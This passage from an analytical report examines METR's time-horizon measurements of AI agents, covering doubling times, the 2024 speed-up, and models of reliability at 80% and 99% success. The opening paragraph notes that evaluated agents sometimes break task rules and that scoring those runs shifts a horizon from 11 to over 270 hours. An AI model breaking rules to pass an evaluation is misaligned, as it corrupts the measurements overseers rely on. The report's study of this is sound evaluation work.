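How METR scores runs in which the agent breaks the rules can matter more than any of these choices. Its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those runs. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. The two higher values are also far beyond the longest tasks in TH1.1. If newer models break rules more often than older ones, the scoring policy will also affect the growth rate.

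### Is human time an even scale of ability?

Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis object that the vertical axis itself is arbitrary, because the time a task takes people depends on much besides its difficulty. Counting the words in a longer text takes longer, for example, though the job is the same. They suggest that one could collect a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that take 20 minutes, and find that GPT-4 scores 50% on both. In their view, a graph with such an axis can't support predictions. Better timings and more tasks would not answer this objection. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis extends it to measures of AI capability in general.

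Marcus and Davis are right that a horizon means little unless it is tied to a particular set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which human time predicted AI success poorly. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts success well overall, though less well than the headline figure suggests. A commenter on shash42's post repeated the original analysis without the very short SWAA tasks. Each doubling of human time still reduced success by almost the same amount, but human time explained only about half of the variation in success, down from 83%.

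Forecasters can reply that they don't need an even scale. They want to know when agents will complete projects that take a person a month, and horizons are already measured in human working time. Some doublings may require more progress than others, but forecasts can still work if horizons keep doubling at a predictable rate.

Nguyen and Fithian's results give this reply some support. Their second model assigns each AI system an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into human time. On the logarithmic chart, METR's published horizons match the rescaled scores almost exactly, and more closely than the second model's own horizons do, because METR's method draws a straight line through the flat stretch instead of following it. Across the range of the suite, METR's chart is therefore close to an even scale of ability, even if the hours on its axis are sometimes wrong.

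Forecasting when horizons will reach a work-month means extrapolating beyond the task suite, since a work-month is more than five times as long as any task in TH1.1. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with task length at the same rate. It could level off after a day, in which case horizons would rise sharply with little gain in ability, or it could climb more steeply and slow their growth. TH2's longer tasks can provide evidence on this, but only if their lengths are right. If experts overestimate how long those tasks take people, agents will seem to find them easy for their length, and this error will look the same as difficulty leveling off.

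## How fast have horizons been growing?

The horizons of the best AI agents doubled about every six and a half months between 2019 and 2025, but since 2024 they have doubled roughly every three to four months. A tenfold gain takes about 21 months at the slower rate and a year or less at the faster one.

### From a straight line to a doubling time

The trend line that METR fits through the logarithms of the horizons has the equation

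log₂ *H* = *a* + *b* × *t*

Here *H* is the horizon and *t* is the release date in years. The slope *b* is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 12/*b* months and horizons grow by a factor of 2^*b* each year.

The fit includes only models that had the longest horizon yet when they were released. It leaves out Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which has a horizon of 101 minutes, because OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 121 minutes, came out a month earlier. Without this rule, small or cheap models would pull the line below the horizons of the best available systems.

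Two models give a rough estimate of the doubling time. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. That is a 9,600-fold increase, or 13.2 doublings in 81 months, or 6.1 months per doubling. METR's regression uses all the record-setting models in between and gives 196 days, or 6.4 months, which METR rounds up to seven. The unrounded figure implies a slope of 1.86 doublings per year, or 3.6-fold annual growth.

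Because the fit uses logarithms, missing a 2-second horizon by half counts as much as missing a 12-hour horizon by half. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are also the only models at the early end of the chart, where a point has the most leverage over the slope, so two models that could barely do any of the tasks strongly affect the estimated long-run growth rate.

METR chose an exponential trend after finding that it fit data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. METR rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no slowdown. An early logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

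### Horizons from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

The table lists record-setting models for which figures are available. Dashes mark horizons quoted without an interval.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 s | – | TH1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 s | – | TH1 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 s | – | TH1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | TH1.1 |
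| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min | TH1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3–10 min | TH1.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 min | – | TH1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min | TH1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min | TH1.1 |
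| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 h | – | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5–66 h | TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | roughly 16 h | – | TH1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – | TH2 |

Most of the figures with intervals come from the table METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026. That table predates the March correction, so its figures for recent models are somewhat too high. The values for o1 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee, and the value for GPT-5.2 follows from his remark that Opus 4.6 doubled it.

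The figures in the last two rows are the least reliable. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Mythos reached the upper edge of what METR could measure, so its true horizon may be well above 16 hours. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is rounded and comes from Faisal's (2026) *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which takes it from The Information's coverage of METR's November update. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar estimate, using Anthropic's internal capability index to infer that the most powerful available models can complete 30- to 40-hour tasks.

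None of these models has a reported horizon near a work-month of 167 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon, a 40-hour week, is about a quarter of that, or two doublings short.

### Why the published doubling times differ

| Models released | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (original paper) | TH1 | about 7 months | – | 3.3× |
| 2019–2025 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6× |
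| 2019–2025 | TH1.1, with TH1 for the three oldest models | 196 days | – | 3.6× |
| 2023–2025 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 days | 4.6× |
| 2023–2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9× |
| 2024–2025 | TH1 | 109 days | – | 10× |
| 2024–2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – | 17× |
| Reported November 2026, start date not given | TH2 | about 3.6 months | – | 10× |

The first row is the estimate by Kwa and colleagues, who already suspected that the trend had sped up in 2024. The last row is from Faisal, and the others are from METR's January post.

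The estimated doubling time depends most on the start date. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled six and a half times in 32 months, or once every 4.9 months. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5, they doubled six times in 18 months, or once every three months. The later start gives a shorter doubling time because it leaves out the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when horizons grew by only half a doubling.

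It also rests on few models. TH1.1 has only 11 record-setting models, and some of those date from 2023. METR gives no confidence interval for either of its estimates since 2024.

Changing the task suite from TH1 to TH1.1 also made the trend steeper. It lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, and raised those of two later models, GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. Over the 32 months from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on TH1 and 91-fold on TH1.1, a difference of three-quarters of a doubling.

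The GPT-4 estimates may have moved so much because they lie on the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where a slight change in task difficulty can shift a horizon by several minutes.

Yet the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The revision left the estimates for the three oldest models unchanged, lowered those in the middle of the chart, and raised those at the end. The points in the middle now fall below the best-fit line, but the slope of that line is the same. METR notes that the fit became slightly less linear.

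The case for a faster recent trend became stronger when METR changed the tasks. On TH1, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run estimate of 196. On TH1.1, the interval's upper end is 161 days, below the long-run estimate. This suggests that growth sped up, but it isn't a proper test, because the long-run trend includes the same recent models and both trends depend on many of the same tasks.

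Smaller choices also affect the rate. METR ran fewer models on TH1.1, so the two fits since 2023 don't use exactly the same set of models. The March correction took up to a third of a doubling off recent horizons. There have been six doublings since GPT-4o, so this would lengthen the doubling time by about 6%. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human completion times matter about as little.

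All this makes the November figure hard to compare with the earlier ones. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, looks like an acceleration compared with the 131 days since 2023 but a slowdown compared with the 89 days since 2024. TH2 also contains different tasks, and the last change of task suite alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

### The break in 2024

OpenAI's o1 was the first **reasoning model**, a language model that writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and o1 reached about 40 minutes that December, which is three doublings in seven months.

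Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether this was a real break. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, looked at four measures of ability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score
- METR's 50% horizons from TH1.1, as logarithms
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

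Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, which for METR's logarithmic data means steady exponential growth. Another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Others curved upward at different rates, and the most extreme reached infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch compared the curves on their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, initially January 2024 for METR's horizons, and measured the curve's error over the following six months. It then added the next data point and repeated the process. Epoch also dropped observations to check whether the ranking of the curves depended on a single data point.

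It also varied which models counted. Some versions used only record-setting models, and others used each company's main numbered releases. One drew a continuous line between records, because companies now release models more often and many small steps can look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in every version.

Epoch found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

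Because of the higher start, METR's doubling time of 89 days may overstate the current pace. If reasoning training gave models a one-off boost as well as a faster rate, a single trend line that begins in early 2024 counts the boost as ongoing growth. Starting with o1 avoids this. Its horizon of 40 minutes and GPT-6 Astra's work week are about 5.9 doublings apart, over 21 months, which gives one doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the November figure. The comparison is rough, since it mixes two suites and relies on a rounded value, but it suggests that 3.6 months is a better estimate of the current pace than 89 days.

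The flat stretch is also an alternative explanation for part of the break. The 2024 jump from GPT-4o to o1 happened mostly within it, which could make that jump look more impressive than it was. But the flat stretch can't explain how fast horizons have grown since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it with a horizon of an hour, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours one year later, which is a doubling every 3.3 months.

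WeirdML V2 was the only measure in Epoch's test whose scores were best predicted by a single straight line. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't directed their reinforcement learning at those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break in the trend reliably. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The test therefore supports a break in the trend for the kind of work METR measures, but gives much less support for one in work that is hard to check.

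Epoch couldn't isolate the cause either, because over the same few months developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models produce reasoning text and spending more computing power on each answer. It also couldn't determine the shape of the growth, because on each individual measure several upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the two lines. The results favor faster growth after 2024 but can't show whether the rate changed once and then held steady or has been rising all along. Moss had the same difficulty with his four growth curves.

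### Was the speed-up temporary?

The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year*, written soon after METR released TH1.1, predicts that horizon growth will slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings by 2027, because reinforcement learning will become more expensive to scale up. While it used only a small part of a company's computing power, a developer could spend ten times as much on it without greatly increasing the total cost of a model. Once it takes up a large part of the budget, another tenfold increase requires a far bigger budget.

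According to the post, the recent doubling time is about 3.5 months. Two years at that pace would produce nearly seven doublings, compared with about three and a half at the old pace. Even a temporary speed-up of that length would therefore leave horizons about ten times longer than otherwise, as if AI companies had skipped two years of ordinary progress. The post also discusses Toby Ord's view that the speed-up came mainly from models using more computing power when answering, which would run into its own limits. Ryan Greenblatt has disputed that view.

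One commenter already saw signs of a slowdown in METR's chart of 80% horizons. The commenter said that progress stalled after GPT-4, climbed steeply as reinforcement learning expanded, and returned to roughly its earlier slope after o3, but at a higher level.

The 50% horizons don't show a slowdown so far. If growth had returned to seven-month doublings right after Claude Opus 4.5, the longest horizon in September 2026 would have been about 14 hours. The reported horizon, a work week, is almost three times that. From Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, horizons doubled about every 3.4 months, slightly faster than the 3.7 months from o1 to Opus 4.5, but the difference is too small to be meaningful given the noise and the change of suite. The prediction that growth would slow in 2026 looks wrong for this measure, though the date predicted for a full return to the old trend hasn't arrived yet.

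Reinforcement learning may have had further to go than the post assumed, or something else may have started driving progress. METR investigated the second possibility at Anthropic in autumn 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI systems doing AI research.

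This finding depends heavily on models that Anthropic hasn't released. thezvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate otherwise stayed the same. METR's horizon chart covers public models, so it could miss an acceleration inside a company until it releases the stronger models.

Naam argues that much of Anthropic's progress came from catching up with competitors. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's figures show a far smaller change. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate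 is 14 points a year since late 2024.

By Naam's rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A rate of 14 points a year therefore means a doubling roughly every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one roughly every 3.7 months. Both are close to the pace of horizons since o1. The ECI can't fully confirm METR's trend, because the rule comes from models that METR measured. But the ECI is a broader index with no timed tasks, and it shows no sign that horizon growth has fallen back to its pre-2024 rate.

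## Which success rate should the forecast use?

An agent with a 12-hour horizon at a 50% success rate fails half of its 12-hour tasks. Stricter thresholds give much shorter horizons. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong (tdo, 2025).

### Why METR measures at 50%

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) explains that METR uses a 50% success rate because it is the easiest level to estimate robustly. The success curve is steepest there, so a small error in the success rate barely changes the horizon, whereas near 100% the curve is almost flat and the same error changes it a lot. For example, if the 80% horizon on a logistic curve is a fifth of the 50% horizon, lowering the threshold from 50% to 49% lengthens the horizon by 5%,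 while lowering it from 99% to 98% more than doubles it.

The choice of curve also matters less at middling success rates. Hamilton (2026) fitted two curves to METR's data and got nearly equal horizons at success rates between 20% and 80%, but very different ones close to 100%.

A 50% success rate is still not a useful standard for someone who has to rely on the work. Marcus calls it a low bar and argues that a graph drawn at 50% doesn't address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. He adds that there is no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether horizons at those levels will keep growing.

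People often fail these tasks too. Only about half of the baseliners' attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and Ord reads from METR's chart a human success rate of about 50% on tasks that take an hour and a half. But a contractor can give up on an unfamiliar task, whereas an employee can ask a colleague or come back to it the next day. The human success rates are therefore evidence that the tasks are hard, not that employers accept work that fails half the time.

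### Measured horizons at 80%

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 59 min | 15 min | 4 |
| o3 | TH1 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 5 |
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 11 h 59 min | a little over 1 h | about 11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | TH1.1 | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least 4 |

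The 42-minute figure comes from a METR researcher's comment on a reanalysis by Jonas Moss, and apparently refers to Opus 4.5. The four-hour figure for Mythos is the approximate value on Naam's version of the chart.

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold, while the 80% horizon grew a little more than fourfold. At face value, agents' ability to solve longer tasks improved faster than their reliability on them.

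Much of that widening probably comes from the fitted curve, because occasional failures on easy tasks inflate the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as solved, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The ratio between the two horizons fell from about 11 to a little over 4, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio a year earlier.

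Fitting other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. Noise in the human times also biases these horizons downward. METR roughly guesses that correcting for it would add 20%, though it can't rule out anything from zero to 50%. Leaving out the public tasks lowers the 80% horizons of many recent models. On balance, the published 80% horizons are more likely to be too short than too long, while METR's checks suggest that the 50% horizons of the strongest models are more likely to be too long.

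The change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos looks more even, at about sixteenfold for both thresholds. That comparison is loose because it mixes two task suites and Mythos's 50% horizon may be well above 16 hours. GPT-5's horizons were also about 25% longer than the previous best model's at both thresholds.

### Two models of reliability

To estimate horizons above 80%, forecasters have to extend a curve into a region with little data. Ord proposed the simplest curve, on which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. The chance of failing in the next moment, for an agent that hasn't yet failed, is the **hazard rate**, and Ord's model keeps it constant. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon *h* acts as a half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

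2^(−*t*/*h*).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task may consist of many steps that all have to go right.

If *h* is the 50% horizon, the horizon at a success rate *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*). This is 0.32 of *h* at 80% and 0.0145 of *h* at 99%. Above 99%, each tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 80% horizon was 0.25 of its 50% horizon, and Ord considers the difference from 0.32 to be within the margin of error.

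METR's logistic curve has a second parameter, its steepness, so the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons can vary from model to model. For a given model, that ratio determines how much shorter the horizon is at any higher success rate. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, 80% means 4 to 1, and 99% means 99 to 1. Multiplying the odds by four always divides the horizon by that ratio. If the ratio is five, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon *h*, because 99 is about 4^3.3 and 5^3.3 is about 200.

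For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the two models give these results:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic with a fivefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 12 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 15 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 5 min |

Ord drew his curve and METR's over the success rates of six agents. His curve fitted some agents better and others worse, and did about as well overall with one free parameter instead of two. It didn't fit the human results. If people succeed half the time on tasks that take an hour and a half, a constant hazard predicts 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the chart might combine people of very different ability.

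Gus Hamilton's reanalysis then tested whether the hazard is constant by fitting a Weibull curve. The curve's shape parameter *k* is 1 when the hazard is constant, above 1 when it rises and below 1 when it falls. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people.

This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted that true success rates are lower than his model predicts for tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and higher for longer ones. With *k* at 0.6, which he takes as typical, the 16-hour agent would have an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 25 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 50 seconds.

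Hamilton interprets the falling hazard as a sign that agents become less likely to fail once they get past the start of a task. The data can't establish this, because METR's scores record whether a run passed, not when it went wrong. The hazard rate is estimated by comparing tasks of different lengths, and Ord had already noted in a footnote that tasks of unequal difficulty produce the same pattern. If each task has its own constant hazard, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones, so the average hazard will seem to fall. The all-or-nothing pattern that Nguyen and Fithian found in repeated runs supports this explanation, because it means differences between tasks account for much of the variation in success.

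The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well. Hamilton found that the Weibull fit better for seven AI models and the logistic for another seven, and a combined analysis slightly favored the logistic. When METR tested several curves on task families left out of the fit, the Weibull and most of the logistic versions predicted similarly well. But Ord estimates that the two curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. He leans toward the Weibull, which he finds more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

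### Are the published 80% horizons ten times too long?

Moss claims that even the 80% horizons are badly wrong. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, he gives every task its own difficulty, since tasks that take people the same time can be much harder or easier for AI. He distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which an agent solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks.

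Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving an average two-hour task, but half of two-hour tasks are much easier than average and half are much harder. It might solve 99% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. Its success rate can rise by at most 20 points on the easy tasks but fall by up to 80 on the hard ones. At the 50% threshold, the gains and losses cancel out.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculates a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of about 50 seconds. METR reports 15 minutes. Moss initially assumed that METR had measured the typical horizon, and concluded that its 80% figures overstated ability roughly tenfold for anyone who gives an agent an arbitrary task.

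METR researchers replied that their curve is closer to the marginal version, because they fit it to every run on every task, including the unusually hard ones. A spread in difficulty makes the fitted curve shallower, which already shortens the 80% horizon. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model with the marginal definition and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent models. He suspected that Moss's model exaggerates the spread in difficulty because it includes tasks whose human times are only experts' guesses, and any error in those guesses looks like a difference in difficulty.

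Moss withdrew his statement that METR measures the typical horizon, but he didn't accept that it measures the marginal one either. METR's March checks count against his tenfold correction. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about two across all the reasonable methods. One of the methods was a rolling average, which takes an agent's actual success rate on all tasks of about the same length, including hard ones. If the published figure were ten times too long, the rolling average should have shown it. Moss's distinction between typical and marginal horizons still matters for statistical models that estimate each task's difficulty separately.

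### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR gives several reasons for not reporting horizons at a 99% success rate. Measuring them would require many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The results would also be far more sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of method.

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on tasks of one length would require it to pass about 300 independent tasks of that length without a failure. TH1.1 has 228 tasks, ranging in length from seconds to 30 hours. Hamilton estimates that telling the Weibull and logistic curves apart by their failure rates on very easy tasks could take 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

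Faulty tasks limit the success rate a suite can measure. If the scoring program for one short task in 50 rejects correct answers, even a perfect agent scores only 98% on short tasks, and the suite can't measure a 99% horizon. People also make mistakes on trivial work. METR mentions research that puts their failure rate between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, so a test at 99% would have to distinguish the agent's errors from those of the people who wrote and checked the test.

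Extrapolating to a 99% success rate would give unstable estimates. For Opus 4.6, extending the published logistic curve to 99% gives a horizon of around 15 seconds. Repeating the calculation with every task under 15 minutes counted as solved gives about four minutes. A handful of failures on easy tasks therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about 16, and using the Weibull curve would change it again.

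### How reliable does an agent need to be?

A user who can check an agent's work needs to compare the cost of checking with the cost of doing the task. Suppose a task takes a person two hours at $100 an hour, a run of the agent costs $10, and a reliable check takes the person 15 minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the task. At a 50% success rate, the average cost per task is $135, made up of $10 for the run, $25 for the check and $100 for the person's work on the half of tasks the agent fails. That is about a third less than the $200 it would cost for the person to do every task.

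An agent saves money if running it and checking its work together cost less than the success rate times the cost of doing the task by hand. At a 50% success rate, they have to cost less than half as much as doing the task by hand. If checking takes as long as doing the task, no success rate is high enough, since running a perfect agent and checking its work would still cost $210 here.

If nobody checks the work and a failure costs $10,000, an agent with a 98% success rate causes $200 of damage per task on average, as much as the person's pay. A commenter on Marcus's essay writes that a developer who reviews each result can keep the successes and throw away the rest, while a company that sends the output directly to customers needs a success rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

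Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because many of an agent's failures come from tasks it can't do, not from bad luck. With independent attempts, an agent with a 50% success rate would succeed at least once in four attempts 94% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so no number of retries would have let it complete much more than two-thirds of them.

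METR has also tried comparing costs directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run.

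The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. People often fail at this work too. Two of the project's leading contributors said in interviews that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Where failed attempts cost little and there is a reliable test, a model that succeeds far less than half the time can still be worth paying for.

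The same formula applies to a month-long project, so a 50% success rate could be worthwhile if a reviewer needed a few days to judge a month's work. But a failure discovered only after delivery does more harm than it would on a two-hour task, and a failed attempt delays the project by however long the agent and reviewer took. Requiring a success rate of at least 80% is more reasonable for projects that other people are waiting for.

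### What a stricter threshold does to the forecast

If horizons at every success rate double at the same pace, a stricter threshold delays the forecast by a fixed time. Let the stricter horizon be a constant fraction *r* of the 50% horizon, and let both double every *D* months. The stricter horizon then reaches any given length later by

*D* × log₂(1/*r*).

The target length doesn't appear in this formula, so the delay is the same for a one-day task as for a work-month. For a fivefold gap, the delay is 2.3 doublings.

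| Model of reliability | Threshold | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 80% | 6 months | 11 months |
| Logistic, fivefold gap | 80% | 8 months | 16 months |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 80% | 10 months | 19 months |
| Constant hazard | 99% | 22 months | 43 months |
| Logistic, fivefold gap | 99% | 28 months | 54 months |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 99% | 37 months | 71 months |

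At the recent pace, requiring an 80% success rate delays the forecast by less than a year under any of these models, while requiring 99% delays it by roughly two to three years. Moss's 80% horizons are much shorter, and using them would delay the forecast for tasks that take a work-month by 14 to 25 months, depending on which growth curve he used.

The evidence reasonably supports assuming that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon. In the original study, the doubling time was 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%, with a margin of error of about 40 days on the 50% figure. METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Hamilton's fits are consistent with this, because stronger models had lower hazard rates but the shape parameter *k* showed no trend. If *k* stays constant, the Weibull horizons at all success rates grow in proportion.

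Marcus's objection still applies at 99% success, where that argument depends on a curve that nobody has been able to test. Small differences in pace matter a great deal there. On the logistic model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would need its 99% horizon to double about 11 times to reach a work-month. Those doublings would take about 15 months longer if each took 5 months instead of 3.6.

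Naam cites evidence from inside OpenAI that the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This can't show that horizons grow more slowly at stricter success thresholds, because the tasks also differed from METR's. A higher success rate also can't make up for unrealistic tasks, which is why Witkin thinks people overinterpret even METR's 80% figures.

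For forecasting month-long projects, an 80% success rate is the better default. It is closer to what users need than 50%, METR measures it directly, and the competing curves still roughly agree there. A forecast at 99% needs a range of years just to cover uncertainty about the curve's shape.

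## Do other coding datasets and technical domains show the same growth?

Researchers who applied METR's method to other software and cybersecurity tasks have also found exponential growth, with doubling times between about two and ten months. The horizons differ much more than the doubling times. In mid-2025, the best models had a horizon of about two hours on METR's tasks but only six minutes on a collection of hacking challenges.

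Few of these datasets include thorough human timings, and the substitutes researchers use can distort both the estimated length of time horizons and their growth rate.

### How to get a horizon from an untimed benchmark

Most benchmarks have no human times for their tasks, and some publish only overall scores.

When researchers don't time people, they usually ask someone who knows the field to estimate how long each task would take. Random errors in these estimates make the success curve too shallow, because some long tasks get labeled as short and some short tasks as long. As with METR's own timings, an error that changes all the estimates by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. But estimates that are too low only for short tasks make early progress look faster than it was, because they stretch the lower end of the time scale. Timing people on a small sample of the tasks can reveal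 this bias but can't correct it precisely.

Hacking contests offer another substitute. Cybench, a benchmark built from them, lists how long the first competitor took to solve each challenge. First solvers are faster than a typical expert, so using their times underestimates both the length of the tasks and the models' horizons.

If only an overall score is available, one can estimate a model's horizon by assuming how steeply success falls with task length and finding the horizon that would produce that score. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of one hour, whatever the steepness. A later model scores 70%. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.8, as in the worked example earlier, its horizon is 2.8 hours. If the curve is half as steep, its horizon is 5 hours. The 20-point gain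 represents 1.5 doublings of the horizon under the first assumption and 2.3 under the second.

The effect of steepness has a simple formula. If *β* is again the steepness of the success curve, and newer models raise the log-odds by *δ* per month on tasks of every length, the doubling time is

*β* / *δ* months.

A short doubling time can therefore mean that models are improving quickly (a large *δ*) or that task length hardly affects their success (a small *β*).

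### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, has 500 tasks taken from issues in open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib. A model has to change the code so that the relevant tests pass, but passing doesn't guarantee that the project's maintainers would accept the change. Contractors sorted the tasks into four bands by how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code.

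Kwa and colleagues assigned every task in a time band the same human completion time, the geometric mean of the band's limits. They then paid for seven timed attempts at six of the tasks to check these estimates.

| Annotators' band | Human time assigned | Average measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 min | 33 min (four tasks) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 min | – |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 h | 2 h 12 min (two tasks) |
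| Over 4 hours | 8 h | – |

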